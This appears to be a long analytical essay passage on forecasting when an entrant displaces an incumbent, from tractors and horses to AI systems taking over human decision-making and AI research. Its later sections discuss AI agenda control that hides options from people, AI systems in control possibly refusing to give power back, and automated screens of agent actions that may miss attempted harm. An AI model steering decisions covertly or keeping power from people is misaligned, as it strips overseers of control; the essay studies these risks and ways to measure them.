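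When the ceiling on an entrant's growth is unknown, fitted curves also tend to put it too low. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, a fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisy data make this worse. An incumbent that relies on such a curve will tend to underestimate its rival. A logit line that assumes the entrant can take the whole market will overestimate an entrant that stalls.

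The table below shows the range for an entrant with a measured advantage of 0.2 a year. The second column gives the 95 per cent range if the advantage is constant and is estimated from five yearly readings, each with a typical error of 10 per cent. The other columns assume a perfect measurement but let the advantage change by 0.01 each year.

| Entrant's share now | Years to reach half, constant advantage | Years to reach half, growing advantage | Outcome if the advantage fades to zero |
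|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 to 33 | 16 | Stalls at 7% |
| 2% | 15 to 28 | 14 | Stalls at 13% |
| 5% | 11 to 21 | 11 | Stalls at 28% |

At these shares, it would be hard to tell a growing advantage from a fading one with five years of data, so a forecast of displacement has to range from about a decade to never.

Early market shares predict the outcome in some markets. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009) found that songs' shares in the first 15 per cent of the data explained about 80 per cent of the variation in their final shares. But those songs all started at the same time, whereas an incumbent starts ahead of its challengers. Ranking competitors by early share would therefore put the incumbent first, even if it was later displaced.

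### Births, prices and new purchases

On American farms, the decline in breeding gave earlier warning of the shift to tractors than the number of working animals did. The number of licensed stallions and jacks peaked around 1915, about 19 years before tractors supplied half of farm power. In 1923, when there were more working animals than ever, breeders were already producing too few colts to replace the herd.

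Nobody could have recognised the 1915 peak in 1915, because a peak is visible only after several lower years, and the dip of the 1890s had not led to a lasting decline. Later, the small recovery in breeding during the Depression might have led breeders to conclude that the worst was over.

In the early 1920s, the price of a horse fell sharply relative to the cost of rearing one, about a dozen years before tractors supplied half of farm power. Comparing horse prices with tractor prices would have given little warning, because the two fell together.

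An ageing stock is not by itself a reliable sign that a technology is being displaced. The average age of farm horses rose by about three and a half years between 1923 and 1935, but the average age of tractors rose more, from about three years in the early 1920s to eight and a half in the mid-1930s. Olmstead and Rhode note that both stocks can be expected to age as a new technology replaces an old one.

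The entrant's share of new investment avoids some of these problems because it takes account of both the entrant and the incumbent. On farms, tractors took the larger share about nine years before they made up most of the power in use, although the measure was briefly misleading in 1932 and 1933, when farmers bought very few tractors. On the roads, the lead time was three years.

By 1930, the total number of telephone operators was still rising, but the falling share of young women among them gave warning of a decline. Recruitment of young red squirrels also fell before adult numbers did, but no dated series shows how many years earlier.

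The longer members stay, the more warning a change in the flow gives. In the earlier hiring example, where 5 per cent of workers left each year, the workforce peaked about ten years after hiring did. If half left each year, the gap would be only one or two years. A futures trader can switch exchanges in a day, so the London exchange had almost no committed customers who would stay after the flow changed.

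### Rates of improvement and shrinking refuges

The bacterial replays showed that the side growing more slowly at generation 500 could still be more likely to win, because it had more useful mutations still available. In computer chess, an outsider could have measured the improvement in time. In about 1996, the best program was 382 rating points behind a strong grandmaster. At the long-run pace of 50 points a year, programs would have drawn level around 2004. On the Swedish rating list, they did so in about 2002, about two years earlier than forecast.

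Few fields have a rating scale or steady progress, which makes it hard to predict when an entrant will catch up. Suppose an entrant's product costs twice as much as the incumbent's, and that ratio has been falling by an average of 10 per cent a year. The two products should cost the same in about seven years. But if the yearly change varies at random by 10 percentage points, five years of records leave the average uncertain by about 4.5 points. The date could then easily be between five and thirteen years away, even before allowing for random variation in future years.

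The incumbent's own rate of improvement matters too, as Christensen's failed forecast for ultrasound showed. A fast-improving entrant is therefore a warning only if it is closing the gap with the incumbent on the tasks customers care about.

Another kind of warning comes when competitors begin to do tasks that only the incumbent could do. On American farms, the main task that still required draft animals was weeding between growing crops, until the general-purpose tractor arrived in 1924. Such models made up 38 per cent of tractor sales by 1935 and 85 per cent by 1940. The London futures exchange began to lose its protected position when the Frankfurt exchange placed trading screens abroad, a year or two before the collapse.

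When a competitor becomes able to do work that only the incumbent could do, this indicates the direction of change better than its timing. In the states from Kentucky to Mississippi, it took until about 1960 for half of farms to have a tractor, some 36 years after a tractor existed that could cultivate row crops. Cheap horses and other local conditions delayed the switch.

The share of the competitor's customers who still use the incumbent's product is a later indicator. In 1940, 81 per cent of tractor farms still kept horses or mules. The figure fell to 72 per cent in 1945, 51 per cent in 1950 and 35 per cent in 1954. By 1940 tractors supplied nearly two-thirds of the pulling power, so this indicator would have given warning only of the horse's final disappearance from farm work.

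### Lead times compared

The table shows the number of years between each sign and when the entrant caught up with the incumbent. For tractors that means half of farm pulling power, for dial telephones half of AT&T's network, and for chess an even match with a grandmaster rated 2700. A blank means there isn't enough evidence for an estimate.

| Entrant and date it drew level | Recovery slows | Entrant passes 10% | Fewer new incumbents | Price falls below replacement cost | Entrant gains in new sales or capacity | Improvement closes the gap | Refuge opens |
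|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm tractors, about 1934 | | 14 | 19 | about 12 | 9 | | 10 |
| Cars on the roads, 1917 | | about 8 | | | 3 | | |
| Dial telephones, about 1936 | | | about 6 | | | | |
| Frankfurt's Bund contract, 1997–98 | | 4 or more | | | | | 1 to 2 |
| Chess programs, about 2002 | | | | | | about 6 | |
| Digital cameras, by 2005 | | | | | about 8 | | |
| Apple and Samsung against Nokia, about 2011 | | more than 1 | | | | | |
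| Grey squirrels, undated | | | seen | | | | |
| Electric cars in Britain, unfinished in 2023 | seen | | | | | | |

The blanks in the table limit how well the signs can be ranked, because a sign with no entry may have been present but unrecorded. The row for farm tractors is mostly full because the government recorded colts, prices and machines every year. A sign that appears years ahead can also be of little use. The Frankfurt exchange's share passed 10 per cent at least four years before it drew level, but then hardly moved until the final year.

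These lead times also come from hindsight. Someone in 1920 would have had to choose among dozens of farm statistics without knowing which ones mattered. A real observer would therefore have had less warning than these figures show.

### Entrants that raised false alarms

Many entrants show the same early signs and then fail. Catford and colleagues note that most introduced species never become dominant or displace natives, and that many cannot establish themselves outside cultivation. In their model, even a temporary supply of an introduced plant's seed reduces its weaker competitors for many generations, although most may eventually recover. Until then, their decline would look like the start of a displacement.

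Among technologies, several new energy sources, American motor ships and the 1.8-inch disk drive also looked like coming takeovers before they stalled or failed.

Financial markets provide one of the few counts of false alarms. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* found that prices did not recover more slowly from small shocks before stock-market crashes, but did become more variable before every crash studied. Variability rose just as strongly on seven other occasions when no crash followed, so an investor who sold each time would often have been wrong.

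Combining signs improves a forecast, but less so when the signs share a cause. Suppose one entrant in twenty goes on to take over, and a certain sign appears before 80 per cent of takeovers but also in 20 per cent of failures. An entrant that shows the sign has a 17 per cent chance of taking over. A second sign of the same quality raises the chance to 46 per cent if the two are independent, but they often aren't. In the Depression, the same slump in tractor sales raised both the birth rate of horses and their share of new farm power, so these two signs that horses were holding on were only one piece of evidence.

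Outside support caused several of these false alarms. Gardeners plant species that cannot spread on their own, investors fund energy sources before they earn a profit, and the Second World War brought a surge of motor ships. Such support can raise an entrant's share without giving it a lasting advantage. Observers can correct for this by measuring growth only where the support is absent, such as in woodland far from gardens or among customers who pay full price. An entrant that gains there while the incumbent is still abundant passes the invasion test from the competition equations.

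## Signs that AI is displacing human decision-makers

American officials counted colts, horses and tractors every year, so the horse's decline is well documented. Nobody keeps comparable figures on who makes decisions, and employment figures are not a substitute, as the case of the mortgage underwriters showed. Applying the earlier warning signs to AI therefore requires first deciding how to measure human influence.

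For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Both could rise while employment and GDP look healthy. The share of decisions depends on what counts as major. For example, software might approve 99 purchases of £10,000 each while a firm's directors decide on one acquisition of £50 million. If all 100 count as major, software makes 99 per cent of the major decisions but controls about 2 per cent of the money. Unsupervised spending is easier to add up, but if a manager approves a thousand payments with one click, they may be recorded as supervised even though nobody checked them.

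### Counting the groups that can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Moon and Boudreaux of RAND, an American research organisation, propose measures that can apply to a parliament, a company board or a military command. The measures draw on *social choice theory*, the mathematics of how groups reach joint decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a group whose members can settle the outcome if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is *minimal* if losing any member would leave it unable to decide. Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are people.

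A five-person committee that votes by majority has ten minimal coalitions, one for each way to pick three members. The table shows what happens to these coalitions under each of the three pathways by which AI reduces human influence, according to Moon and Boudreaux.

| Committee | Minimal coalitions | All human | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 groups of three | 10 | 0 |
| Three people, after automation removes two seats | 3 groups of two | 3 | 0 |
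| Three people and two AI systems | 10 groups of three | 1 | 0 |
| Two people and three AI systems | 10 groups of three | 0 | 1 |
| Five people voting on an AI system's shortlist | 10 groups of three | 10 | 0 |

The committee of three is an example of *human disenfranchisement*, in which fewer people take part in decisions. Two people can now decide what used to take three, but a count of AI members would show no change because everyone who votes is still human.

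In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain votes. When they hold two of five seats, people still have a majority, but they can win without AI support only if all three agree. If the two AI systems always vote alike, they need only one person's vote to win. With a third seat, AI systems can decide without human support, and people can no longer decide without AI support. A gradual increase in AI members can therefore suddenly change which group is able to overrule the other.

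An AI system may control the result in the last row, even though that row looks as safe as the first. Suppose two committee members rank three proposals in the order A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. In a vote between two proposals, A beats B by three to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. A system that chooses which two proposals reach the committee can therefore make any of the three win, although all five people vote freely. Moon and Boudreaux call this *agenda control*. One way to show it is to count the system as a member whose consent every proposal needs, so that each minimal coalition consists of three people plus the AI system.

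In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms because people never learn of the options an AI system leaves out. He writes down his own ideas before he asks a model anything. An organisation could similarly have people occasionally draw up a shortlist unaided and compare it with the system's.

Moon and Boudreaux's model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be a human dictator as easily as an AI system, so interpreting the measure requires knowing who is in the coalition. The count can also miss informal deference. If two members of the all-human committee always vote as an AI system advises, the committee behaves like the one with two AI seats, even though its membership has not changed.

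### Adoption is not the same as loss of power

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online essay, objects that many proposed measures do not separate uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, for example, people may just be getting more done. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction with the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation, and so has lost a skill without losing power. Deferring to another's judgment can also be sensible, as the underwriters' case suggested.

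Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. The override rate is ambiguous on its own. If reviewers never overrule a sound recommendation, then

override rate = error rate × share of errors caught

An organisation's override rate might fall from 10 to 2 per cent over several years because the system's error rate fell by the same amount and reviewers still catch every mistake. The override rate would also fall to 2 per cent if the system's error rate stayed at 10 per cent but reviewers now caught only a fifth of the mistakes. The organisation's records would look the same in both cases, but in the second it has lost control of the system.

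The essay proposes telling careful reviewers from the others by sending them all cases they ought to flag and seeing whether they do. In its example, the careful reviewers would catch all the planted errors and the others would catch about 20 per cent. The test needs a fair number of cases, because a reviewer who catches 20 planted errors out of 20 could still be missing about one error in seven, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A reader of the essay adds that planted errors mostly test for failures somebody expected. The test may also miss a reviewer who spots a problem but keeps quiet for fear of liability, or an organisation that responds too slowly to a correct warning.

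Catching errors is of limited use if nobody can do the work without the AI system. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutions in place. Boudreaux gives three reasons why losing human control might be permanent: AI systems in control might not give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing systems embedded in many institutions would be costly and complex.

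Only the last two apply to earlier machines. Dial exchanges could not refuse to return calls to the operators, but AT&T would have had to recruit and train a new workforce to bring operators back. A company could test its dependence on AI by running a department without it for a week. The drill would reveal missing skills while there was still time to rebuild them, but not whether the company could afford to work without AI for years while its rivals used it.

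### What AI companies report about their own research

The most detailed figures come from the companies that build AI. AI research is an unusual occupation, but it matters because AI systems that take it over also help determine how fast AI improves.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its latest figures in *Research acceleration* on 18 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main ones. Anthropic published its own figures in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an earlier Anthropic experiment that tested the research judgment of its AI model, Claude.

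| Reading | Earlier | Latest | Yearly rise on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finished unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | 1.8 |
| Four-to-eight-hour tasks that they finished unaided | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) | 2.2 |
| Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude led | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | at least 7.1 |
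| Selected research sessions in which Claude chose a better next step than a person | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | 1.3 |

OpenAI's figures measure how often agents succeed, not what share of the work they have taken over, and the hours are estimates of how long a person would need. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. The figures understate progress if those tasks get harder as agents improve, and overstate it if researchers learn to avoid tasks that agents fail at.

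Success also varies widely by task. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. For now, human engineers who do that kind of programming are partly protected from displacement. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that humans are still central to AI development. In an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration*, the company wrote in September that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

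On that account, agents have taken over tasks but not the most important decisions. Agenda control is the pathway to watch, because agents that run the experiments and summarise the results can influence which ideas look promising to the people who choose among them, even if those people keep all their formal authority.

A test outside the two companies had more modest results. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general index of capabilities. A model can finish half of the shorter tasks and still fail to match an employee on a whole job.

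Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent is closer to a share of work. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind it, using a scale from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* explains that the scale divides research at an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates it. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, adds that AI collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the research but did not work fully autonomously on any of it.

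According to the same report, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic said it screened every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Reviewing a billion decisions in a month, at ten seconds each, would take about 17,000 people working full time, so software must do nearly all of the screening. Like a low override rate, the low blocking rate could mean either that the agents rarely attempt anything harmful or that the screen misses much of the harm they attempt. Testing the screen with planted errors would help show which.

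The experiment on next steps comes closest to measuring decisions instead of tasks, since choosing what to try next is a large part of research. But BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* explains that every session came from just before a researcher made a bad choice, so a score above 50 per cent does not mean that Claude generally has better judgment than a researcher. A fair comparison would also include sessions in which the researcher chose well. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence, because it compares two Claude models. Anthropic cautioned that Claude had not yet shown it could choose which problems matter most.

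### Extending the line from two points

The logit line that described tractors and detergents can also pass through Anthropic's two figures. If Claude led 1 per cent of the work at the end of February and 26 per cent at the end of August, the slope is

(ln(0.26/0.74) − ln(0.01/0.99))/6 = 0.59 a month

At that pace, Claude would be leading half of the work by about 24 October 2026. The slope is more than twice that of the Bund contract in its final year in London, the steepest of the earlier cases. Reuters dates the 1 per cent to March instead of February, which would move the halfway point to mid-October.

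A straight line fits any two points, so the fit is not evidence that the process follows one. A curve with a ceiling fits them just as well. If Claude could never lead more than 40 per cent of the work, the same two figures would put its share at about 39 per cent by the end of the year. The figures also cannot show whether the share rose steadily or jumped when Anthropic introduced a stronger model.

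The scale may exaggerate how abruptly things changed, because a task counts towards the 26 per cent only once AI leads it. If a quarter of the work had been just short of that point in February, a small general improvement would have moved all of it past that point at once. A grandmaster's defeat by computers looked sudden for the same reason.

Benjamin Todd, who also extrapolated Anthropic's internal data, expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and considers near-full automation plausible by the end of that year (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). His mid-2027 date is about eight months later than the date on the logit line, though "leading the research" may require doing more than half of the work. Epoch AI warned in June that such extrapolations rely on what is easy to measure rather than on how close AI is to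 doing the research itself.

AI's share of the work can also rise without people doing any less. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that AI changes what work a company does. Suppose people do 100 units of research, and AI then adds 35 units of cheap experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. AI now does 26 per cent of the work, but people still do 100 units. They have lost influence only if the extra experiments begin to determine what the company does next.

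### Does AI's share speed up its own rise?

If AI systems speed up the research that improves them, each gain in their share could make the next one easier, which would be tipping. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI doing research, and found no bottleneck that would prevent more.

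METR's conclusions carry weight because it saw evidence that outsiders cannot see. But they are hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

Comparing two companies at different stages could in principle help distinguish tipping from an advantage that grows steadily with time, as comparing two regions can for an invading species. But OpenAI's task success rates and Anthropic's ratings measure different things, so they do not yet allow this comparison. If both companies used the same definitions, their next few measurements would be much more informative.

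Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked workers to judge how well AI performed tasks from their own occupations. They distinguish *crashing waves*, in which AI suddenly masters a small set of tasks, from *rising tides*, in which it improves more continuously across many. In more than 17,000 evaluations covering over 3,000 text-based tasks, they found little evidence of crashing waves. This is consistent with AI's abilities improving smoothly, but work could still shift to AI suddenly, because many employers may switch once it meets the same standard.

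### Fewer recruits and willing users

Among horses, squirrels and telephone operators, the number of new entrants fell before the total did. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for the same sign in American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that since the spread of generative AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to it had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

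AI is not the only possible cause of the fall in junior hiring. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms were cutting back after heavy hiring during the pandemic. The study controlled for shocks that affected a whole firm, but this would not account for a slump that hit junior posts hardest. Junior staff also make few major decisions, so the effect on decision-makers would come later, when firms have fewer experienced staff to promote to management.

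The ratio economists calculated for horse breeding could be adapted to detect this earlier. Suppose a professional qualification costs £60,000 and raises earnings by £6,000 a year. A student who expects that premium to last 20 years will gain, but one who expects AI to remove it after five will recover only half the cost. Enrolments could then fall while qualified people still earn as much as before. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to cut back on training for the same reason. As with colts in the 1890s, a fall in enrolments would be a poor warning if it reflected only a temporary slump.

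National surveys of AI use are weaker evidence of displacement. The US Census Bureau, for example, asks businesses whether they use AI. A firm that uses it to correct letters and a firm that lets it set prices can both answer yes. Such surveys would be more informative if they included questions about who makes the final choice and how often people change the AI system's answer.

Sharma and colleagues used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a user might form false beliefs, let the model make value judgments for them, or act against their own values. They call this *situational disempowerment*. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, most often where users discussed personal matters such as relationships. In some, users repeatedly asked what to write to a partner and appeared to send Claude's words unchanged. A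 few later regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me".

These conversations mostly show potential harm, because researchers can seldom see what users did afterwards. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The people giving ratings may have changed over that period, so the trend does not prove that users in general became more deferential.

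Users also gave these conversations a higher rate of approval than average. Their approval matters because an entrant can displace an incumbent without conflict when people choose it. Companies that train models on such ratings may unintentionally reinforce the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues found that even a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer. They also expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before competing with AI alone. If such teams win business while expressing their members' values less faithfully, human influence could shrink even in workplaces that still employ people.

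### People own assets, make rules and can refuse

People can tax AI and own shares in the companies that make it, whereas red squirrels had no such power over grey squirrels, nor horses over tractors. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales separates the question of whether AI systems gain power from the question of whether people lose it as a result. The answer to the second depends partly on the kind of power. People and AI systems can both become able to do more, but if AI systems gain the power to overrule people, people lose the power to overrule them.

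People who own a share of the machines that replace them receive income from those machines, and by spending it they influence what the economy produces. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP. But most consumers earn their money by working, so ownership protects people with large holdings far better than those who live on wages.

People also make the rules, which at present often favour the entrant. Employers pay taxes and social contributions on human labour and must meet minimum wages and safety standards, while AI systems face few equivalent costs. Suppose a worker costs £40,000 a year, including £10,000 in tax and contributions, and an AI system could do the job for £32,000. The firm saves £8,000 by switching, even though the worker costs £2,000 less than the AI system before tax and contributions. Unlike the growth rate of the Oriental fruit fly's larvae, this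 advantage comes from law, and a government could remove it by changing the tax.

Refusal is harder to maintain. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people then decide whether to walk through. He argues that merely expecting very advanced AI could abruptly change how societies behave, which he calls a *social singularity*. Such a reaction could slow AI down or send countries in different directions. It would be an outside shock that hurts the entrant, much as returning pine martens hurt grey squirrels in Ireland.

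When one firm or profession refuses to adopt a new technology, business tends to move elsewhere, as it did when the London futures exchange lost the Bund contract. A rule restricting AI across a whole market would keep business from moving to domestic competitors, but not to foreign ones. It would also have to overcome opposition from customers who like what AI offers them.

### Are people like horses?

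The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses in 1966, warning that technology might make both unnecessary. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) gives three reasons to expect a better outcome for people. AI and people differ in what they do relatively well, so each can specialise. New technology and equipment make human workers more productive, whereas a horse cannot drive a tractor. People also own the AI systems and will spend some of the proceeds on things that other people make.

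Tabarrok's argument about specialisation depends on whether AI is a *perfect substitute* for human labour, meaning that it replaces people at the same rate in every task. If one AI system can do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists, it is not a perfect substitute, and adding more AI raises what an extra person can contribute. By contrast, he thinks engines were about equally superior to horses at everything. Even workers with and without degrees are imperfect substitutes for each other. Tabarrok acknowledges that higher output does not guarantee higher wages, since the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises.

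The history of tractors does not support that last claim. Early tractors could not do every job, so tractors and horses were imperfect substitutes for decades, but tractors still replaced horses.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay that answers such optimism, explains why specialisation did not save horses. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse is relatively better at ploughing, which economists call its *comparative advantage*. If it ploughs one acre, the tractor can haul an extra 10 ton-miles. But if the profit on those 10 ton-miles is less than the cost of keeping the horse, the farmer does better without it. Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that a horse has a best use, but doesn't guarantee that this use covers its upkeep.

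Better equipment also helped horses for a long time. A horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road. Railways cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one within about three years. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because trains brought goods that horses then had to deliver. Forecasts of the horse's disappearance were wrong for generations, until engines could do nearly all of its work. People have found new jobs after each wave of automation, but that could also end once machines can do nearly all of their work.

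Cheaper goods may not rescue wages either. Hay halved in price between 1910 and 1930, which lowered the cost of a horse, but other costs such as shelter and care probably fell less. In the discussion below the essay, its author sets out a small model for people. Output comes from people working with equipment, and from machines working alone:

Y = Aₕ·L^α·Kₕ^(1−α) + Aᵣ·Kᵣ

L is human labour, Kₕ is the equipment that people use and Kᵣ is the stock of machines that need nobody. Aₕ and Aᵣ measure how productive each arrangement is, and α is usually about two-thirds. Investors put money wherever it earns most, so as Aᵣ rises they stop buying equipment for people. If gₕ and gᵣ are the growth rates of Aₕ and Aᵣ, wages grow at the rate

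(gₕ − (1 − α)·gᵣ)/α

In the model, wages hold steady if human-operated technology improves at least a third as fast as full automation. If automation improves by 10 per cent a year and human-operated technology by 1.5 per cent, wages fall by about 2.75 per cent a year and halve in 25 years. The model assumes that the output of people and machines is interchangeable, which Tabarrok disputes, and it omits any preference for human service. It still shows that his point about equipment depends on two growth rates, and no one can yet forecast either with confidence.

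Another reader of the essay notes that horses also became less useful as cities rebuilt their streets for cars. The same would happen to people in a company where most of the work is done by AI systems that exchange information faster than anyone can read it. An employee there would contribute less even if their abilities hadn't changed, and each AI system the company added would strengthen the case for adding another.

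Tabarrok says his argument would fail if progress in general intelligence stalled while robots improved greatly, because machines would then replace many workers without adding much to growth. He says it would also fail if people came to spend most of their income on something that only AI can supply, such as status goods in a virtual world. He considers both unlikely.

The comparison with horses is weakest on ownership, because horses owned nothing and bought nothing. But people can receive income from assets without controlling them, as an heir does when living comfortably on a trust that other people manage. Shareholders in a company run by AI systems would be in a similar position unless they could understand its decisions, reject the bad ones and find people able to take over.
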